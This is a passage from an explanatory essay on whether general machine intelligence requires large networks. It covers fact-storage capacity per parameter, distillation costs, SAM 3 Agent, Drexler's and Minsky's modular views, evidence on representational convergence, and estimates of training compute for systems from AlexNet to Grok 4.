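*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this storage by training models on short biographies of invented people. The researchers chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and all the details of one person carry about 48. With names included, the biographies of 20 million people contain about a billion bits.

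They then trained networks of many sizes and used how well each one predicted the details to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. The limit was consistently about 2 bits per parameter, so the details of the 20 million people would fill a network of roughly 500 million parameters. The networks reached this limit after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. They could answer questions with these facts, not just repeat memorised sentences.

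*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from a second method. Networks trained on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, stopped memorising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two experiments measure slightly different things, but either figure gives a rough estimate of how much a detector can store. This table uses 2 bits per parameter, and its last column compares each network's capacity with the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li consider more than enough for the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

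| Network | Parameters | Capacity for facts | Share of 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest YOLO detectors | 3 million | 6 million bits | 0.04% |
| DETR | 41 million | 82 million bits | 0.6% |
| SAM 3 | 850 million | 1.7 billion bits | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 7.6 billion bits | 54% |
| A typical small language model | 7 billion | 14 billion bits | 100% |

A network of DETR's size could hold the details of about 1.7 million invented people, but only a small part of an encyclopaedia. One of SAM 3's size could hold a respectable general education. Real networks would hold less, because much of the text on the web isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk with one part useful text and showed the network each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold. Marking the useful text with its source, much as a web address would, reduced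 the loss to a factor of two.

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, better training should not help small models to know more. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the results fit a line of roughly

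share of answers correct = 0.24 + 0.16 · log₁₀ N,

with N in billions of parameters. A language model of SAM 3's size should therefore get about 23 percent, one with 7 billion parameters 38 percent, and one with 70 billion 54 percent.

Li then compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test somewhat favours this result, because Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller one answered and a larger one did not. Even so, this filtering can't easily explain such a large gap between the predicted and actual gains.

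Li concludes that reasoning, reading and following instructions can be fitted into fewer parameters over time, but facts can't. Only the claim about facts comes from the new measurements, while the claim about skills relies on the densing law. If both are right, a small network could have these skills but store few facts. That matters less if the system can look facts up in a database, which uses no parameters. The storage limit therefore sets a minimum size for a network that must answer from memory, but not for a general system as a whole.

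### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Small models often owe something to large ones. In distillation, engineers train a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the story about the soup in the freezer, ordinary training supplies only the word that came next, "frozen". A teacher supplies a probability for every word, perhaps 0.5 for "frozen", 0.3 for "solid", 0.1 for "ruined" and almost nothing for "purple". The student's training objective is to make

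−Σ_w p_teacher(w) · log₂ p_student(w)

as small as possible at each position in the text. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so one sentence shows the student several sensible continuations and how likely each one is. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015. A looser version trains the student on text that a larger model has written. Microsoft used a good deal of such text, along with carefully filtered web pages, for Phi-3-mini.

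The teacher can account for nearly all the computation. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A student with 4 billion parameters then learns from the teacher's probabilities on 1 trillion tokens:

- Running the teacher on those tokens takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and token, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

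The student's own training accounts for 0.4 percent of the total training compute. Even if the teacher's training is divided among 100 students, each student's share is 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the student itself.

Whether to include the teacher depends on what the figure is for. Someone asking how small a general network can be should leave it out, since the student has 4 billion parameters however it was trained. Someone asking whether a laboratory could have built a small general network without building a large one has to include it. A company deciding whether to train another student should count the cost of running the teacher but not the cost of building it, because the teacher already exists.

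Some evidence suggests that small models don't need to be made by compressing large ones. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with versions that other developers had compressed by distillation or by pruning, which removes parameters. The compressed versions usually had a lower density than the originals. Better data and longer training therefore seem to explain more of the decline in size than compression does. Small models may still depend on large ones, though, because the better data may include text that large models generated or selected.

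Detectors also have teacher models, including the language models that checked SAM 3's training masks. In one experiment, Carion and colleagues removed all food and drink pictures from the training data, then had an existing version of SAM 3 and the language models label new ones without human help. As the number of pictures grew, a detector trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on labels that people had checked. If we count the teacher's compute for Phi-3-mini, we should count it for SAM 3 too.

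### A small detector that a language model uses as a tool

A detector may not have to become general itself if a general model can use it. Carion and colleagues built such a combination, called SAM 3 Agent. It handles requests that are too complicated for SAM 3's short noun phrases. A language model that can also take in images acts as the coordinator. It receives the picture and the request, and has four commands available:

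1. outline everything in the picture that matches a noun phrase;
2. examine each of the resulting masks separately;
3. return some or all of the masks as the answer;
4. report that nothing in the picture fits the request.

SAM 3 carries out only the first command. A program then draws the masks on the picture in different colours, numbers them and gives the marked picture to the coordinator.

In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a banner with an equation made of pixel-art characters that look like Mario, and the request is for "the stronger Mario". The coordinator, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, infers that this means the character on the right of the equation. It prompts SAM 3 with "stronger Mario" and then "Mario", but neither phrase produces any masks. Its third attempt, "pixel character", produces four, and the coordinator selects number 2 from the marked picture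 and returns it. SAM 3 supplied the outlines, and the language model did all the reasoning about the equation and which character was stronger.

Difficult requests can take up to 60 steps, and each adds a picture to the coordinator's input. To keep the input manageable, the program deletes earlier masks and attempts but keeps a list of the phrases the coordinator has already tried.

The coordinator can also cause the failure. One request was for a black object that protects you from the rain, held by a person in jeans. The coordinator correctly turned this into "black umbrella", and SAM 3 found suitable masks, but the coordinator then selected the wrong mask.

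This table gives results for six coordinators, all using the same SAM 3. ReasonSeg contains requests that require some reasoning, and its score is the average overlap between the returned and correct masks. The OmniLabel column gives the AP for boxes that match free-form descriptions.

| Coordinator | Parameters | ReasonSeg | OmniLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7 billion | 63.0 | 36.7 |
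| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 8 billion | 70.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72 billion | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 235 billion | 73.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 67.1 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 74.0 | 45.3 |
| Best earlier system | – | 61.3 | 36.5 |

Even the smallest coordinator narrowly beat the best earlier systems, although Carion and colleagues had not trained the combination for either test. The previous best system on ReasonSeg had been trained on examples from that collection. On RefCOCO, an older collection of simpler requests, SAM 3 Agent's best score was 75.5, below the 85.1 of a system trained on the collection. Carion and colleagues suspect that trained systems learn the labellers' habits, and they blame faulty or idiosyncratic labels for most of the agent's low scores. Their examples support this explanation but don't show how much of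 the 10-point gap it accounts for.

The detector didn't have to grow for any of this, and its training objective is the same as when it works alone.

### Drexler's services and Minsky's agents

SAM 3 Agent joins two networks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a large enough collection of specialised systems, which he calls services, could do everything a general system could. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and bounded time and resources.

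A fixed list of services can't cover tasks nobody has thought of. Drexler answers that developing AI is also a set of tasks, which include collecting data, choosing a design, training it and testing the result. Services can take over these tasks one by one. When no existing service can handle a request, the development services build a new one. The collection is general because it can keep adding services, without any single service having to do every job or pursue goals of its own.

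Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related argument about people. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as many simple parts, which he calls agents, none of which is intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, an agent named Builder relies on others that begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Find does roughly the job of an object detector. Builder alone only switches other agents on and off, but together with all the agents it controls, it can build a tower. Minsky argued that intelligence comes from the variety of the parts and the ways they work together, not from any single principle.

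The forum essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts this view with the possibility that one compact method works well across all real-world problems. Much of its evidence comes from the brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds do better with human faces. These findings make the brain look like a collection of specialists, but the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that the specialists may share one general way of learning. The essay is presented as exploratory, and the brain evidence seems compatible with either view.

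*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, another forum essay, offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks will outperform a single general one on any real business or military objective, given equal data and computation, but it reports no experiment. It also argues that a network with frozen parameters can't carry out a plan with several stages because it can't keep track of which steps it has completed. SAM 3 Agent is a counterexample. Its networks are frozen, but the coordinator keeps track of what it has done through a list of the phrases already tried.

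A thousand narrow networks the size of DETR would have 41 billion parameters in total, more than ten times as many as Phi-3-mini. They would still save computation in use, because only the network needed for a task has to run. Many large language models already work in a similar way, using a mixture-of-experts design in which the network contains many blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network with 32 such blocks used under 9 percent of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network of the same total size. The difference between one large network and a collection of small ones therefore depends partly on what is counted as a single network.

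### Whether the coordinator is the general part

The main objection to all these combinations is that their generality lies in the part that coordinates the others, and that this part is large. SAM 3 Agent seems to confirm this. The smallest coordinator in the table has eight times as many parameters as SAM 3. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter coordinator with a 72-billion-parameter one from the same family, while keeping the detector unchanged, raised the ReasonSeg score by almost 8 points. The language model interpreted the request, chose the phrases and judged the results. SAM 3 could not begin to look for the stronger Mario on its own, though the language model could still discuss the banner.

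Defenders of the combination can argue that the detector does work the coordinator does badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the best coordinator, scored only 30.6 on ReasonSeg when it drew the masks itself. The size a coordinator needs is also falling. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters came within a point of the older Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion. However, the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it acts, and this extra computation on every request partly offsets the benefit of having fewer parameters. Llama 4 Maverick is far larger than either model but did worse than both, so size is not the only thing that matters.

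The newer the tasks, the more a coordinator must be able to do. If all requests belong to 1,000 known types, choosing the right service takes at most about 10 bits, so a very small classifier could do it. Minsky's Builder is a switch of this kind. But there was no ready-made service for finding the stronger of two cartoon characters, so the coordinator had to break the request into steps that SAM 3 could do, notice that two attempts had failed and come up with a third. Chollet defines intelligence largely as the ability to handle this sort of novelty.

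Drexler's proposal has the same problem when the collection has to take on new tasks. If its services can together build a system for any new task from modest amounts of data, the collection acquires skills efficiently over a wide range of tasks. Chollet's formula would then give the collection a high score even if every service in it scored close to zero. Drexler could accept this, since he claims only that no single part has to be general. His proposal is a good reason to think that general capability doesn't require one general network, but a much weaker reason to think that the whole collection could be small.

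### What is left of the claim that size is necessary

General capability does not require a network larger than the largest narrow ones. Phi-3-mini is far more general than ViT-22B, with about a sixth of the parameters and, excluding the compute used by its teacher models, a fifth of the training compute. A laboratory that wants generality and already has a network with a few billion parameters would do better to change the training objective and data than to add parameters.

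A general network probably does have to be larger than an ordinary detector. This is close to certain for a network that must answer from memory, because of the storage limit. DETR's 41 million parameters could hold well under 1 percent of the facts in an encyclopaedia and a shelf of textbooks. The case is much weaker for a network that can look facts up. It would still need enough parameters to understand language, break an unfamiliar request into parts and detect its own mistakes, but no experiment described here has measured how many. The 7 billion in SAM 3 Agent is only the smallest size that Carion and colleagues tried. To find the minimum, researchers could train coordinators of 40 million to 1 billion parameters, give them all the same database and detector, and see below what size they fail on requests unlike any in their training.

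## What success at one task shows about general intelligence

Although a cat detector is not generally intelligent, its success might be a sign that general machine intelligence is on the way. There are three common arguments for this. The detector may be an early step toward general intelligence. The procedure that trained it may be able to learn anything. Or its features may already describe the world in much the same way as a general system's would.

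### Whether narrow successes are steps on one road

Journalists and companies often describe a new result as a first step toward general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives three examples: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3. Mitchell blames decades of overconfident forecasts on four fallacies, including the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

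The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. People who assume a continuum from the earliest programs to human-level AI will count every improvement, however trivial, as progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

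A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, by perhaps 20 metres, but can climb no further once it reaches the top. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, yet later rockets took people to the moon. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to whether a method will keep working.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a success should change somebody's mind:

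new odds = old odds × P(success, if the method leads to generality) / P(success, if it doesn't).

Success at unfamiliar tasks is much better evidence that a method leads to general intelligence than a high score on a familiar task, because a dead-end method is much less likely to achieve it. Suppose somebody puts the odds that a method leads to general intelligence at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the method then produces an excellent cat detector. If a promising method would do this 90 percent of the time and a dead end 80 percent of the time, the odds rise only to 0.28. If the method instead produces a network that does many tasks nobody trained it to do, and a promising method would do this 60 percent of the time and a dead end 10 percent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5. These percentages are invented for illustration.

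As of 2026, the first-step objection looks right about Deep Blue. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) includes a family tree of AI systems that puts Deep Blue on a branch of rule-based programs, separate from the neural networks behind today's language models. The objection is weaker against GPT-3, which was a step toward the general systems of 2026, since companies built those largely by enlarging models of its kind and training them further. However, GPT-3 could already do many tasks without being retrained for them, so it is a poor example of a narrow system.

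Dreyfus and Mitchell both expected common sense to be the main obstacle, and Mitchell wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to give it to machines. GPT-5's high score for general knowledge, which includes common sense, shows that language models have since acquired much of it, apparently from predicting text. The obstacle was smaller than Mitchell's paper suggests, although she had left open whether more layers and more data could produce understanding. Her criticism of the inference still holds, because companies did not build these systems by improving chess programs or cat detectors.

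### One learning procedure for every task

The argument from a common method is that if the brain learns to see, hear and plan with a single procedure, a machine with the right procedure for seeing might be able to learn to hear and plan too.

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the best-known case that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is uniform. *The life of the cortical column* describes his proposal that the whole cortex consists of columns of cells that perform the same computation on whatever input they receive. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". In his view, a region handles vision because its input comes from the eyes. As evidence, he cited counts of the cells in narrow cylinders of tissue, which came to about 110 in every region.

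Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested part of this idea by sending visual input to the auditory cortex of ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains the surgery, which built on earlier work with hamsters. In newborn animals, the surgeons damaged one of the optic nerve's normal targets and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory relay in the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that relay, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. Sur's group found that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

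The researchers then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay to check that the animals were relying on the new route, and the ferrets still responded to lights as lights. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets stopped doing so.

This is strong evidence that the auditory cortex can support some visual behaviour. *Against cortical reorganisation* objects that noticing a light requires only generic signal detection. The behavioural test did not show that the ferrets could use the cells' response to angles. But this objection weakens the claim that the region took on a new function more than it weakens Mountcastle's proposal. If the auditory cortex can process light without changing how it works, it probably shares some computation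 with the visual cortex.

Another objection to Mountcastle's columns is that stained tissue shows no borders between them, as *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* notes. Mountcastle later proposed much thinner "minicolumns", whose cells were supposed to connect mainly with one another. But in one set of cells from a cat's visual cortex, 90 percent of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. Purves and colleagues, quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*, argue that columns are a by-product of how synapses form and may have no function.

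A cortex without columns could still use one learning procedure everywhere. A more relevant objection to that idea is that the cortex's regions are not blank to begin with. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex starts as a sheet with common features, and genes then divide the sheet into regions. Neural activity only partly directs how the finer structures inside those regions form.

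Even a perfectly uniform cortex would not show that the procedure used to train SAM 3 can learn everything, because nobody has shown that the cortex learns by backpropagation. Ferrets also have a cortex but can't do algebra, so the right procedure is not enough without the right size, experience and innate structure.

### What carried over from image recognition to language models

Machines provide more direct evidence that one method can work for different tasks. Mitchell credits the rise of deep learning after about 2010 to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better ways of training. All three helped first with image recognition and then with language.

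The chips were graphics processors, designed for video games. In 2012, the same year as the network with the cat unit, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two of them to train an image classifier, now called AlexNet, in less than a week. In that year's ImageNet competition, its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Graphics processors suit neural networks because each layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and these chips do thousands of multiplications at once. The multiplication is the same whether the numbers describe pixels or words, so language researchers could use the same chips and much of the same software.

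Residual connections came from a problem with deep image classifiers. In 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the pictures used for training. A plain layer replaces its input x with a new list of numbers F(x). They changed the output to

y = x + F(x),

so that each layer only has to learn what to change. If a layer has nothing useful to add, it can make F(x) zero and pass its input on. During backpropagation, the slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 carries corrections back to early layers even where F′(x) is close to zero. This let the Microsoft team train ResNet-152, with its 152 layers. Two years later, the Google researchers who designed the transformer put residual connections around every main step of it. GPT-3, a transformer with 96 layers, relies on them throughout.

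Language researchers adopted computer vision's practice of gathering very large datasets from the web, but they did not reuse its data or labels. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Vision researchers also adopted methods from language. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it is now the basis of the vision models ViT-22B and SAM 3.

AlexNet's success was good evidence that deep networks trained by backpropagation would work on other problems, but not that AlexNet itself would become general. GPT-3 used none of the parameters AlexNet had learned from pictures. It's also easy to pick out the successes in hindsight. Convolution, which slides a small filter across the whole picture, was central to AlexNet, but large language models mostly do without it. Nobody could have known in 2012 which parts of the method would matter for language.

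### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

A trained image network might also share more with a language model than a training method. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one way of representing the world. The title alludes to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and larger networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

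The hypothesis concerns which things a network treats as similar. If f(x) is the list of features a network produces for input x, the similarity of two inputs is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. An image network and a language model have different features, but researchers can compare their similarities if they have pictures with captions.

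Huh and colleagues used 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures most similar to it in the image network's representations. They then found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption in the language model's representations, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. A picture with two pairs on both lists scores 2/10, or 0.2. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs, with a maximum of 1. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

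Better language models had higher similarity scores with image networks, up to 0.16. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more visual tasks also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods push the similarity of two things a and b towards

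log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. Suppose cats appear in 1 percent of scenes, sofas in 2 percent and both in 0.1 percent. By chance, both would appear in only 0.02 percent, so the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. If every scene had exactly one picture and exactly one description, the probabilities would be the same in both media, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

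### Criticism of the convergence results

A score of 0.16 is well above chance but far from 1, and later work disputes how to interpret it. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) examines when such similarity appears, and predicts it is more likely between media that carry much the same information, such as pictures and their captions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that several measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have longer lists of features, which raises some scores by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report only the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recorded the score τ that only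 the top 5 percent of shuffled results would beat. They then replaced the original score s with

max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ].

If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.07. The correction cut the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure that compares all the similarities at once, but left it near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. Networks seem to become more alike in which things they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements become more alike.

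A collection of 1,024 pictures is also so small that the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. An image network might then pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. The score for pictures and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of networks trained on the same medium still scored 0.35 to 0.62. When the paper instead compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection, the score for pictures and text held steady, so the two kinds of network do share broad categories.

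Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that poor captions partly hide the trend. The correlation between a language model's similarity to an image network and its score on the MMLU exam was 0.66 with careful human descriptions and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. The table gives the main scores, all based on ten neighbours.

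| Comparison | Size of collection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Best pair of image and text networks, Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Image and text, Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| The same two networks | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Image and text with good captions, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | Above 0.3 |
| Two networks for the same medium, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | About 0.5 |

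The reply by Herbst and colleagues supports the trend, but because they used the small collection again, it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail. They also found no significant link between similarity to an image network and success at school mathematics problems.

Most of these studies compare features without testing what the features do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether part of one network would work inside another. For each word, they found the change to a network's features that most increases its tendency to produce that word, both in a language model trained only on text and in another model that takes in pictures. Using 1,446 words, they then fitted a single rotation to align the two sets of changes.

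Murphy and Brostow then took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in the text-only model, two words they had not used to fit the rotation. They rotated this difference and added it to the second model's features for a photograph of a dog, and the second model then output "elephant". That model had trained on both pictures and text, which might explain the match, so they repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. A rotated word raised the score of the matching class above almost all the others. The method also worked in the other direction, from classifier to language model.

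This is the best evidence that even a narrow classifier shares some structure with a general system. The shared part covers the names of objects, which is what a classifier learns, but not why Obama's toe on the scale is funny.

Huh and colleagues say their argument is roughly in line with the claim that scale is enough for high levels of intelligence, but they limit it to systems that have to do many tasks well. A narrow system may use shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world. Consistent with this limit, they found that CLIP became less similar to language models after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect a larger cat detector to become general.

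A network may perform well without well-organised features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to split information that belongs together into redundant pieces and to tangle behaviours that should be independent. If so, two networks could recognise cats equally well even though only one has features useful for much else.

### Moravec's paradox

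The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. We can therefore reasonably expect an excellent chess player to be able to plan a journey. Expecting the same of a machine that plays excellent chess is much riskier, because the pattern comes from testing people.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain does both so well that people don't notice how hard they are. Deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", evolved recently.

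Mitchell shows how experts have gone wrong by ignoring this. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that machines could soon do almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. That was a fair guess for finding a cat, but no program of the time could explain the locker-room scene, much of which people can also take in at a glance.

The paradox is not a reliable forecasting rule either. Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people but among the hardest for machines includes holding a conversation, which language models now do well. The enormous amount of written conversation on the web might explain this exception, but evolution can't.

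Even success at a closely related task can be misleading. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019 after the equivalent of 200 years of practice. As Sublime points out, it could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. A human beginner can easily try a different race or map. DeepMind later trained separate networks to cover all three races.

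Language models are a partial exception, since training that improves a model usually raises its scores on many tests. But even GPT-5 did far better on general knowledge than on vision, a gap that would be very strange in a sighted person.

### The case that deep learning cannot become general

If success at one task is such weak evidence of success at the next, perhaps no collection of successes shows that neural networks can become general. Sublime argues that deep networks are a poor basis for AGI because of the way they learn. He expects an AGI to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, adapt to new ones, create new ideas, reason with common sense and remember problems it has already met. He also expects it to surpass people, which is more than generality requires.

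He cites AlphaStar's trouble with new maps as one example of poor adaptability. It's good evidence about a network trained on one game, but weak evidence about all neural networks, for the same reason that AlphaStar's victories were weak evidence of general intelligence. Recent models' high scores on ARC are some evidence against the claim that networks can't work out new rules.

Mitchell's broader explanation for such failures is that networks learn shortcuts. A network may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. The extent of this weakness depends on the training. ViT-22B, for example, relied far less on texture than most vision networks do.

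She also doubts that intelligence can exist without a body, since human thought depends so much on movement, emotion and the senses. If so, that is a reason to doubt any system trained only on stored text and images. But machines may not have to think the way people do, and language models have acquired a very wide range of abilities without a body. Her argument is more convincing for physical skills, where robots still have far less experience to learn from.

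Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. The proof doesn't show that training will find the right parameters, or that a realistic amount of data would be enough. An argument against deep learning therefore has to be about how networks learn rather than what they can represent. The strongest version is that they need far more experience than people do and normally stop learning when training ends.

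This matters most for memory, one of the requirements on Sublime's list. Engineers can partly make up for a network's lack of long-term memory by saving notes outside it, such as SAM 3 Agent's list of phrases already tried. The list keeps the agent from repeating a failed search, but it doesn't make the network better at choosing the next phrase.

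## What narrow and general systems cost to train

GPT-4's final training run took about 40 million times as many arithmetic operations as AlexNet's. OpenAI never published GPT-4's total, so that figure is an outside estimate, as are most figures for recent models.

### How researchers estimate training compute

For a language model, the usual formula is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Backpropagation then computes one set of slopes for the parameters and another for the features in each layer. Each set takes about as much work as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was

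6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula assumes that the network uses each parameter once per token. AlexNet instead slides the same small filters across the whole picture, reusing their parameters many times. It has 60 million parameters and went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Treating each picture as one token would give 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of the accepted figure. For networks like this, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications that the design requires for each training example.

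Companies often keep a model's parameter count secret. Researchers can then estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reached, and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its hardware and training time. For some other models, it had to estimate compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this second method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was more than four times too high.

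Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence. It expects "confident" entries to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even these wide margins hardly matter when comparing systems that differ by a factor of a million.

The figures also leave out failed runs and experiments. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the training compute for 123 important systems but counts only the final run of each. Developers often train a network several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report how much compute that took.

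### Training compute from AlexNet to Grok 4

The table covers nine systems. Its last column gives a rough cost in dollars, based on the chip that Carlsmith priced at $10,000 in 2020, which does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If such a chip runs for three years at a third of full speed, it does about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $3. This price leaves out electricity, buildings and staff.

| System | Year | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip cost at 2020 prices |
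|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Labels pictures | 5 × 10¹⁷ | $1.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | Labels pictures | 10¹⁹ | $30 |
| SAM 3 | 2025 | Finds and tracks objects | Roughly 4 × 10²¹ | $12,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Plays Go | 2 × 10²³ | $600,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Writes text | 3 × 10²³ | $900,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Writes text, reads pictures | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $60 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Writes text, reads pictures | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $110 million |
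| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Writes text, reads pictures | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | $190 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Writes text, reads pictures | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.5 billion |

The estimate for SAM 3 is the least certain. If its 450-million-parameter image encoder split each image into 256 square patches and processed each of the 5.4 billion image-text pairs once, training the encoder took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. More passes over the data and the later training on masks would add to that.

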